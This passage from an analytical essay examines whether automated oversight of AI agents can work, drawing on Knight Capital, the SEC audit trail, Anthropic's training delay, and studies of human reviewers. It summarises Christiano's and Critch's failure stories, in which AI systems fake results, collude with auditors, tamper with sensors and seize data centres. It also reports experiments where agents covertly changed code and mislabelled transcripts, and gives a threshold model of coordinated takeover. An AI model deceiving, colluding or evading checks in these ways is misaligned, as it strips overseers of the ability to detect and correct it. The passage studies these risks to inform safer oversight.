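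The SEC also settled for slower reporting than it had proposed. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* notes that the proposal required firms to report in real time, while the final rule bars exchanges from demanding the data before 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Data that arrives this late can help investigators reconstruct a crash but can't be used to stop one.

This history counts against a short slowdown. If supervisors need ten years to build a record of agents' transactions, a slowdown of a year or two would end long before they finished. It counts less against a slowdown with conditions attached. Automated trading continued throughout those years, so a firm that delayed the record lost no business. If agents could not manage more than a tenth of a bank's deposits until a working record existed, the companies selling the agents would have a strong reason to help build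 it. They would also have a reason to lobby for a cheap and useless one, so a regulator would have to test the record before lifting the limit.

Share trading in one country is a single case, and other institutions may move faster. But EU lawmakers set a deadline for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and then postponed it. This is at least a second example of rules taking effect late while firms keep deploying automated systems.

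### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026, Amodei (2026) repeated his call for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own, mainly a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he says the purpose is to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

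Anthropic is using the time mainly to secure its systems and to improve alignment, the work of making a model act on human values and intentions. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it is improving the data and exercises it uses to train its models.

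Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the delay may grow if the company is dissatisfied with its progress in January, and that smaller-scale research will continue in the meantime. Anthropic has also delayed deployment, postponing the general release of some advanced models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has still released new models in recent months, including updates to its best ones.

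Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. The delay is short compared with the reforms in the table, but a company can reassign a hundred employees far faster than a regulator can get competing exchanges to agree on a common record. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down without being forced to. It does little about aggregate behaviour, because the work concerns Anthropic's own models and systems, and a bank run could involve agents from several companies, all of them secure.

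### Rivals, lost benefits and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei agreeing that nobody should "trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He therefore wants legislation that would apply to every leading developer. One of his proposals is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

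Legislation in one country does not bind rivals abroad. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei puts the US lead over China at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up roughly a ninth to a quarter of it. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger and the worry manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

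Competition from rivals is a much weaker objection to slowing deployment than to slowing development. US regulators can decide which agents may move money out of US bank accounts regardless of what models China builds, and such a limit does not stop US companies from improving their models. Some business could still move to countries with looser limits, and a trading firm might do so more easily than a household could move its savings.

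Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, makes this point himself. Based on the Reuters estimate of extra interest, holding agents back for a year could cost savers up to $79 billion. Most of that interest would come out of banks' profits, so the loss to society as a whole would be much smaller.

Acemoglu and Lensman would delay only the uses whose harms would be severe and hard to undo. They add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, so time spent on good rules may shorten the wait. But the planner in their model adds up everyone's income and gives no special weight to a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. The case for delay is therefore stronger for savings agents than for medical research.

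The remaining obstacle is competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement to build AI more slowly could look like such a restriction. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman agreed in response on the need to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

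On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

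Pricing agents that keep prices high without exchanging messages raise the same legal question of whether rivals who respond to one another in public have made an agreement. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements. A company that delays its own model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did, faces much less risk. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would also avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves.

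## The case that automated oversight would fail

A waiting period that bound every company would remove careful companies' fear of being overtaken by faster rivals. Without one, companies have a reason to let machines make more of their decisions, and then to let other machines check those decisions because people are too slow. Some researchers expect this competition to make automated oversight unavoidable, but they also expect it to fail. They reject premise 4, that automated overseers can detect harm as it forms and stop it.

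### Christiano's story

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one such failure in 2021, in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" refers to a gap between the goal developers train a system to pursue and what people want. In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money, design weapons and build other AI systems. Investors rush in, the US government fears that falling even a few years behind China would make the US irrelevant, and people then lose control in six steps.

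1. They start to judge by results. Nobody can evaluate a factory design or an investment plan any more, so people look at whether the products sell and whether their account balances rise.
2. Some of the results are fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, defending drones give up a city but corrupt its communications so that all seems well.
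3. People strengthen the checks. They penalise any fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. This works, because AI systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later.
4. The checks become too complicated to follow. Machines build the sensors and keep the records that trace a drone attack to its owner. People know that the attacks have stopped, but they do not understand the system that stopped them.
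5. Warnings lose their value. Some AI auditors always find a problem, which they cannot demonstrate in a way people would understand, and others always find nothing wrong. People can no longer tell a real warning from a false one.
6. By now, years of training have shaped the whole apparatus to ensure that nobody reports trouble. Machines eventually tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene. The records show good news forever, while people are dead or powerless.

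A lack of reported problems is good evidence of safety only while people can still discover the truth by other means. Each new check also gives AI systems an incentive to get better at hiding problems. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gave the example of a system that tampers with a server to conceal an error. If people notice and penalise it, training might teach the system to stop concealing errors, or to conceal them only where nobody will look. Both would avoid the penalty, and he thought it unclear which one the system would learn.

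Behaviour resembling the early steps has appeared in experiments that Anthropic described in 2026. AI agents in simulated workplaces covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes, but people caught them. No experiment yet shows the later steps, in which human checks stop working altogether.

The people in the story could still have shut the machinery down at an intermediate stage, but they kept it running because stopping unilaterally would have left them militarily weak. Brunnermeier similarly doubts that regulators could switch off the algorithms a market depends on.

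Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. It assumes that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that it lies at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales, which roughly means that each assumption has a 10 to 20 percent chance of holding to at least that degree. If the three were independent, the probability of all of them holding would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 125. But harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, so the true figure should be higher.

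This estimate also covers only one story, not every way oversight could fail. Christiano thought a less competent society might break down much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and nobody able to correct it. In his 2023 talk, he put the chance of the broader outcomes in which AI systems collectively take control at "tens of percent".

### Critch's production web

Shortly before Christiano published his story, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told a similar one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many AI systems or their owners. In the story, software that helps managers make decisions becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that use it negotiate and deliver faster, so their competitors must adopt it or fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy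 and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another and form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it.

People benefit at first because the web of firms sells them goods very cheaply. The low prices make it hard to prove harm in court, since US competition policy is based mainly on whether consumers lose out. Company directors become unsure whether the firms still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing other goals, people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

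In one version of Critch's story, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries ask for less, attract the firms and grow rich. The stricter countries then loosen their rules or lose influence. An automated overseer would face the same difficulty, because a government that feared losing business could weaken the overseer's thresholds however well the software worked.

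Critch thinks the common cause is competitive pressure, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and anyone can take the lead. Similarly, if one firm in the production web were halted, another would take over its business.

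His example of a sudden war applies the idea to human approval. Two countries each deter attack by threatening total retaliation, and one country's detection system malfunctions. In one version, the system launches the weapons itself. In the other, it gives false information to the officers responsible for ordering a launch, and they order one. Human approval makes no difference here, because the officers' only information about what is happening comes from the faulty system.

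Critch wants to make each AI system care about human survival, and also to reduce competitive pressure and design ways for firms and countries to cooperate. He considers both kinds of remedy arguably necessary. One admiring reader of the post objected that Critch assumes too much efficiency, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may refuse to deal with automated companies. This makes the production web less certain, though inefficient firms might only delay it.

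### Gradual disempowerment

Most of Critch's story could happen without any machine plotting against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments could become more like these states.

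Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode human oversight, because firms that keep it strict would lose ground to firms that delegate more. They also think AI labour will be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely. They still suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the profit firms lose by obeying it.

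An automated overseer might do exactly what its operator asked and still leave people with less control. A government whose monitor reliably halted harmful trading would gain power over the economy just as it came to need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues call this problem shifting the burden. In their example, a state distributes AI's profits to unemployed citizens, which solves an economic problem but leaves the citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Markets and governments that check one another today could both drift away from human control.

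The paper says nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing this. It suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. It also proposes AI delegates that would argue for people's interests as fast as other machines operate.

The argument is theoretical and assumes that AI will replace human labour almost completely. Estimates of the danger are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that led to extinction.

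### Must each machine be misaligned?

If these disasters can happen only when individual machines are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their owners want, overseers could prevent them by checking one machine at a time. Christiano and Critch argued about this in the comments on their two posts.

Christiano said that every machine in his own story is misaligned. The adviser picks the Ponzi scheme even though it can predict that its client will be unhappy on discovering it. An aligned watchdog would explain to people how the sensors might fail, but the watchdogs in the story only frighten or reassure them. He thought that Critch's firms must be misaligned too, because shareholders would not end up with nothing if each firm's systems served them. An automated chief executive that served its board would warn the directors where the company was heading.

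Critch replied that the directors might hear the warning and carry on. In his account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions fit the directors' wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano still counted this as misalignment, because the system keeps its owners content day to day while drifting away from what they want.

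They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an owner who reinvests 95 percent of income when the average is 99 percent. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, then by the time the average fortune has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's has grown about 6,900-fold. The owner's share of all wealth has then fallen by less than a third. Christiano roughly estimated that it would halve, and he thought even that was a very slow way to lose. Critch feared that small advantages would add up, and that people trying to keep their influence would invest in the firms that ignored human interests.

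Critch also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one. If each of a million systems had a 99.99 percent chance of behaving well, about a hundred would probably misbehave. An overseer that checked them one by one would have to find those hundred, or the other systems would have to contain the damage.

If Christiano is right, checking individual systems could prevent the outcomes in both stories, provided the overseer can tell an honest system from one that only appears honest. People lose that ability in his story. Even a perfect check of individual systems would pass the savings agents at the hypothetical bank, because each does what its owner wants. An honest agent could tell its owner that thousands of others were about to withdraw and that the bank might fail, but this would only give the owner a stronger reason to withdraw quickly.

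Another participant in the discussion pointed out that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of powerful countries if extinction were approaching, and that those few leaders could force a slowdown. The argument is persuasive for extinction, which no leader wants, but weaker for a bank run, where the first savers to withdraw their money avoid the loss. Christiano accepted that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining, so somebody would still need to arrange cooperation among their owners.

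### What economists expect of hired agents

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that more capable machines would make their owners worse off. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to a 2019 essay in which Christiano first argued that AI would pursue whatever people can measure at the expense of what they want. Hanson's objection also applies to the 2021 story, though he was not replying to it.

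Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Suppose a saver hires a human adviser. Careful work costs the adviser $100 in time and raises the chance of a $1,000 gain from 30 to 80 percent. The saver cannot see whether the adviser does the work, so pays a bonus only if the gain appears. Because the work raises the chance of a bonus by 50 percentage points, the bonus must be at least $200 to be worth the adviser's $100. With a $200 bonus, an adviser who does the work receives $160 on average, $60 more than the work costs.

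Economists call that $60 an agency rent. In general, if *c* is the cost of the work, and *p* and *q* are the chances of success with and without it, the smallest possible rent is

*cq* / (*p* − *q*).

The saver keeps $640 on average, less than the $700 that would remain if the saver could watch the adviser, but far more than the $300 expected without an adviser. If everything doubled, the rent would double to $120 and the saver's gain would double too. Hanson expects AI to follow this pattern, with larger losses but still larger benefits. He points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, and still find modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing officials, and suspects that the child would do better with more capable ones.

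The result depends on whether the saver can see the gain. Suppose the adviser can forge a convincing account statement for $20. The adviser then earns $180 by forging, compared with $60 by working honestly. The saver's real gain averages only $300, and paying the $200 bonus leaves $100, which is worse than having no adviser. Most models exclude forgery by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. Economists have rarely studied principals who understand much less than their agents, so the small rents in their models are weak evidence about that case.

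Christiano also replied that his argument does not require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems richer as a group until they had more influence over the future than people did. People might also be richer, but they would be worse off if a conflict followed.

Hanson's objection is strongest where people can check results without relying on the systems they use. An accountant can count a bank's cash, and an engineer can measure how much power a station supplies. Bank runs and price spikes are also hard to hide, so the ending Christiano describes is a poor guide to the most immediate problems in finance. That ending fits better where the overseers produce all the evidence about their own performance.

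### Overseers with different incentives

One way to keep independent evidence is to have overseers that gain by exposing one another. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as the participants' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. He mentions auditors, competitors and red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. An overseer rewarded for each concealed failure it found would forgo that reward by joining a cover-up.

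In his 2023 talk, Christiano said he expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems even if everything goes well. He thought a single badly behaved system would usually not matter, because many others would oppose it or report it to people, but he saw a danger that they would all fail together.

Automated oversight could fail suddenly, without any gradual decline. Suppose each system would gain 1 unit from a successful takeover and lose 9 from a failed one. A system can then expect to gain from joining an attempt only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. While the systems expect one another to resist, none joins and all behave well. If a shock such as a war weakened human control enough to push the expected chance past 90 percent, they would all suddenly have reason to join. People could learn little from years of good behaviour about what would happen then.

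The calculation assumes that the systems share a goal that a takeover would serve. Overseers that were trained differently and given different goals would be less likely to share such a goal. However, developers might build the overseers from similar models. Researchers have found ways to compare the errors that such models make.

Giving overseers different incentives also helps only if someone can judge which overseer is right. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people have both sceptical and reassuring auditors but cannot tell which are right. Rewarding auditors for exposing failures would work well for a bank's accounts, where a human accountant could confirm the finding, but badly for a factory full of machines that nobody understands, where an auditor could earn the reward with a plausible false alarm.

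### The pace of change

In Christiano's story, it takes roughly three years to go from a world that seems somewhat strange to one in which technology has advanced far beyond human understanding. He thought three years was a little fast and guessed the change would take between 3 and 30. He wrote that a much faster change would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

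In the story, the sensors really improve only when people anticipate a new kind of failure or recognise a true warning. That work is slow, and by the end it is hopelessly behind the automated economy. Given thirty years, people could take apart many more suspicious factories and learn which auditors had been right. Christiano thought that the pace would depend partly on regulation. This gives advocates of slower deployment another argument, provided that people test the auditors while they can still understand the answers.

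## Whether people can keep pace

People can test an automated auditor only if they can follow the work it audits. Premise 2 of the argument for automated overseers holds that people cannot follow agents' activity closely enough to correct it in time. The premise combines three limits: how long a person takes to notice a problem and act (reaction time), how much they can check in a day (volume), and whether they understand what they are looking at (comprehension). A faster alarm doesn't help a reviewer who has thousands of actions to check, and adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can tell a good result from a bad one.

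### Reaction time: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight was a US broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

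The fault lay in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

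The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. They referred to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth had no working counter, so it kept trading after it had filled customers' orders. It turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion worth of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion worth of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10 percent, so other investors paid or received the wrong price too.

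Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in under a second if the positions grew evenly, but the limit did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from.

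Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router went on trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Slow reactions therefore explain little of the loss. Staff had missed 97 warnings and then tried to diagnose the fault before stopping it. They could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, but nobody had decided in advance when to do so. The duty officer at the hypothetical bank described earlier had only six minutes but had a list of prepared options. Knight could at least shut down its own system, but no single firm could have shut down the whole market in the flash crash of 2010.

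Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

### Volume: 200,000 actions a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 200 actions a day, and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each action. The reviews take 6 million seconds, or about 1,667 hours. With an eight-hour day and no breaks, the company needs 208 full-time reviewers. In general the number of reviewers is

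*R* = *A* × *n* × *t* / *W*,

where *A* is the number of agents, *n* the actions each takes in a day, *t* the seconds per review and *W* the seconds a reviewer works in a day, here 28,800.

Thirty seconds is a plausible time for a review, but it is not enough for a reliable one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, a harmless-looking file that it has built from the raw invoices.

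With an ordinary approval prompt, volunteers took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55 percent of the forbidden requests. With the best design, which restated the user's restriction and showed where the file had come from, they took 33 seconds and approved 24 percent. At those speeds the company would need about 113 reviewers using the ordinary prompt, or about 231 using the best design.

Careful reviewers also refuse some legitimate requests. Volunteers using the best design refused 14 percent of them, which at the company's scale would mean about 28,000 wrongly blocked actions a day. Real reviewers would see far fewer violations than the volunteers did, so they would probably refuse fewer requests and also check less carefully.

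Many users avoid the burden of review by approving actions without checking them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and growing less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

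The company could check less. The table compares the labour needed to review every action with the labour needed for three lighter methods. It assumes that 2 percent of actions are irreversible and that 50 totals, such as money paid out, summarise what the agents do.

| Method | Checks a day | Time per check | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200,000 | 30 seconds | 208 |
| Irreversible actions only | 4,000 | 30 seconds | 4 |
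| A random 1 percent | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 50 totals, once an hour | 400 | 1 minute | 1 |

A random sample finds common faults and misses rare ones. If reviewers sample a share *q* of actions and *k* actions contain the fault, the chance that at least one of them lands in the sample is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*.

If reviewers check a random 1 percent of actions, they have a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that affects 300 actions, or about 90 percent if they miss a quarter of the faulty actions they check. A single disastrous payment has a 1 percent chance of being checked. Sampling would also not reveal the run on the hypothetical bank, because every transfer is sensible on its own.

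Reviewing only irreversible actions guards against disastrous payments, but someone or something must first decide which actions need review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested letting users write the rules for this themselves. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

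The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful with the ones that remained. Most had chosen "ask" and then said yes, and people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through under the rules. A third group used an automated reviewer, which blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the overreach than the rules did.

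Watching totals takes the least labour, and it is the only method in the table that could reveal a bank run. It works when totals move slowly, as defenders of human oversight say many do. However, a badly chosen total can hide most of a problem. Knight had $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, but its net position was only $350 million because its purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. A total also does not show which agent or program is responsible, and Knight's staff lacked that information.

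### Verification as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the shortage of reviewers will hold back the whole economy. Computing power keeps making it cheaper for agents to do a task, but checking the result still takes human time and experience. Unchecked output may be worthless or harmful, so the amount of useful work depends on how much people can verify.

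In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's pay, *t* the time before the truth about the result comes out, and *S* the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience lets an expert judge sooner, but experienced experts also earn more. If one expert has an *S* of 1 and earns $60 an hour, checking a task with a *t* of one hour costs $60. If another has an *S* of 2 and earns $150, it costs $75. Better checkers can make checking more expensive.

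A firm can safely give a task to agents if they do it more cheaply than people and the firm can afford to check the result. When agents are cheap but checking is expensive, the firm profits by skipping the check. A 30-second review by someone paid $30 an hour costs 25 cents. If an agent saves the firm 10 cents an action, reviewing every action loses money. The firm would still skip the reviews even if each unchecked action did an average of 50 cents' damage to other people, unless the law made it pay for that damage.

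Catalini and colleagues call the end of this process a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while its real usefulness collapses. They also expect fewer people to be able to check agents' work, because agents take over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from. They cite research that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

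The paper presents a theoretical model, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a standard test on new software, the model counts that check as production. Verification then includes only the checks that machines cannot yet do, so it must depend on people. How much of that work remains is an empirical question, and the amount could shrink as well as grow.

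The model also fits some harms better than others, because its main obstacle to checking is a long wait to find out the truth. In a bank run, the truth is known within minutes and is easy to confirm, but the money has already gone by then.

### Comprehension: the Data & Society study

Checking also fails when the checker has enough time but cannot see what went wrong. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory and interviewed people who build and use agents. The team turns ordinary laboratory work into repeatable tests of whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do it in a way scientists would accept. Passi and Singh looked at three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it beforehand.

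Auditing is the most common approach, but auditing only the final answer can be misleading. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

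Going through the agents' steps can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Someone checking that answer would need half an hour to read the messages at a typical speed.

Live monitoring adds time pressure, since the overseer has to interpret the same mass of information while the agent keeps changing its plan. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few telling signs instead of everything. The lead researcher on the testing project used one such sign to check a task that involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for that pattern. If it was missing, something had gone wrong earlier.

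The plot would not reveal every error. Python and MATLAB, two of the programming languages in use, number items from zero and from one respectively. An agent that passed data between them carelessly could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look right. There is also less evidence on live monitoring than on auditing, because the laboratory examined its agents' work after each run and did not watch them continuously.

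Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The team disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. With short instructions, the agent chose its own method and did slightly worse in a small trial. Detailed instructions gave away much of the solution and used more computing. A user who has to spell out every step may save little or no effort by delegating the work.

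Passi and Singh conclude that an approval button achieves little unless users also know the system's weaknesses, can see what matters and can control what the agent does. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to provide these conditions, along with staff time and the authority to halt work. Their cases come from one laboratory and do not show how often such errors occur. The team did find the fruit fly error, so experts with time and access to the records can understand what an agent did. Most people who approve agents' work have less expertise, time and access.

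### Experiments on people who supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people with basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, and in others it failed a visible check. In the rest, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect, such as a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

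Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain this. Much of this checking was the wrong kind, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

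Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds, an agent that is nearly always right would be among the hardest to supervise.

The tasks were short and artificial, and the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so 28 in 71 is not a general error rate. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After seeing their first-round results, participants improved from 28 to 51 percent.

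### What better tools could change

Reaction time is the easiest of the three limits to relax when a harm unfolds over minutes. Knight needed an alert that somebody would read and a rule about when to disconnect. If an officer had unplugged the router after five minutes and losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $51 million instead of $460 million. Being able to undo actions would also give people more time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, found that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the AI model.

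People cannot stop harm that is over in seconds, whatever tools they have. The only defence is an automatic limit, and Knight's account limit could have been one if the firm had connected it to the router. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, which followed codified rules and needed no AI.

Tools can also increase how much each person can handle, but only by a limited factor. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers used a dashboard to supervise several coding agents at once. They completed tasks 63 percent faster, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

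If its reviewers gained as much speed as these developers, the company would need 128 reviewers instead of 208. If it then ran ten times as many agents, it would need about 1,280. Long and colleagues also cite measurements showing that coding agents produce text six to nine times faster than an adult reads. A tool can shorten what people have to read, but only by leaving things out.

Comprehension is the hardest limit to overcome with a better display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each and a new way of presenting an agent's work. With the new design, people in the last study found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

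The display that Hossain and colleagues tested did better, mostly because it gave people facts that an ordinary prompt leaves out. Arranging those facts well helped less. People approved 33 percent of forbidden requests when they saw the facts as a plain list in time order and 24 percent when the display connected them, a difference that could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version. A display also cannot supply the expertise that separated the advanced programmers from the beginners.

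In real use, software would have to work out the facts for such a display. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and in a separate test it detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When they let it block actions itself, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43 to 5 percent for one agent. People who rely on the display depend on the monitor, because they won't see a violation it misses. The monitor also checks one agent's actions against one user's restrictions, so it would allow every withdrawal in the hypothetical bank run.

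## Whether acceptable systems can do harm together

Premise 3 is that agents can do serious harm together even when each one acts acceptably. Researchers have studied when this happens by putting AI agents into simulated markets, and economists have looked for signs of it in real prices.

### Why similarity matters

Suppose 1,000 trading agents all make small errors, sometimes buying or selling a little too much. Most of the errors cancel out if they are unrelated, but they add up if the agents tend to err in the same direction at the same time.

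The variance, *s*², measures how widely one agent's errors vary, and its square root, the standard deviation *s*, is roughly the size of a typical error. The correlation, *r*, measures how alike two agents are. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. If *N* agents each have variance *s*² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

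*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

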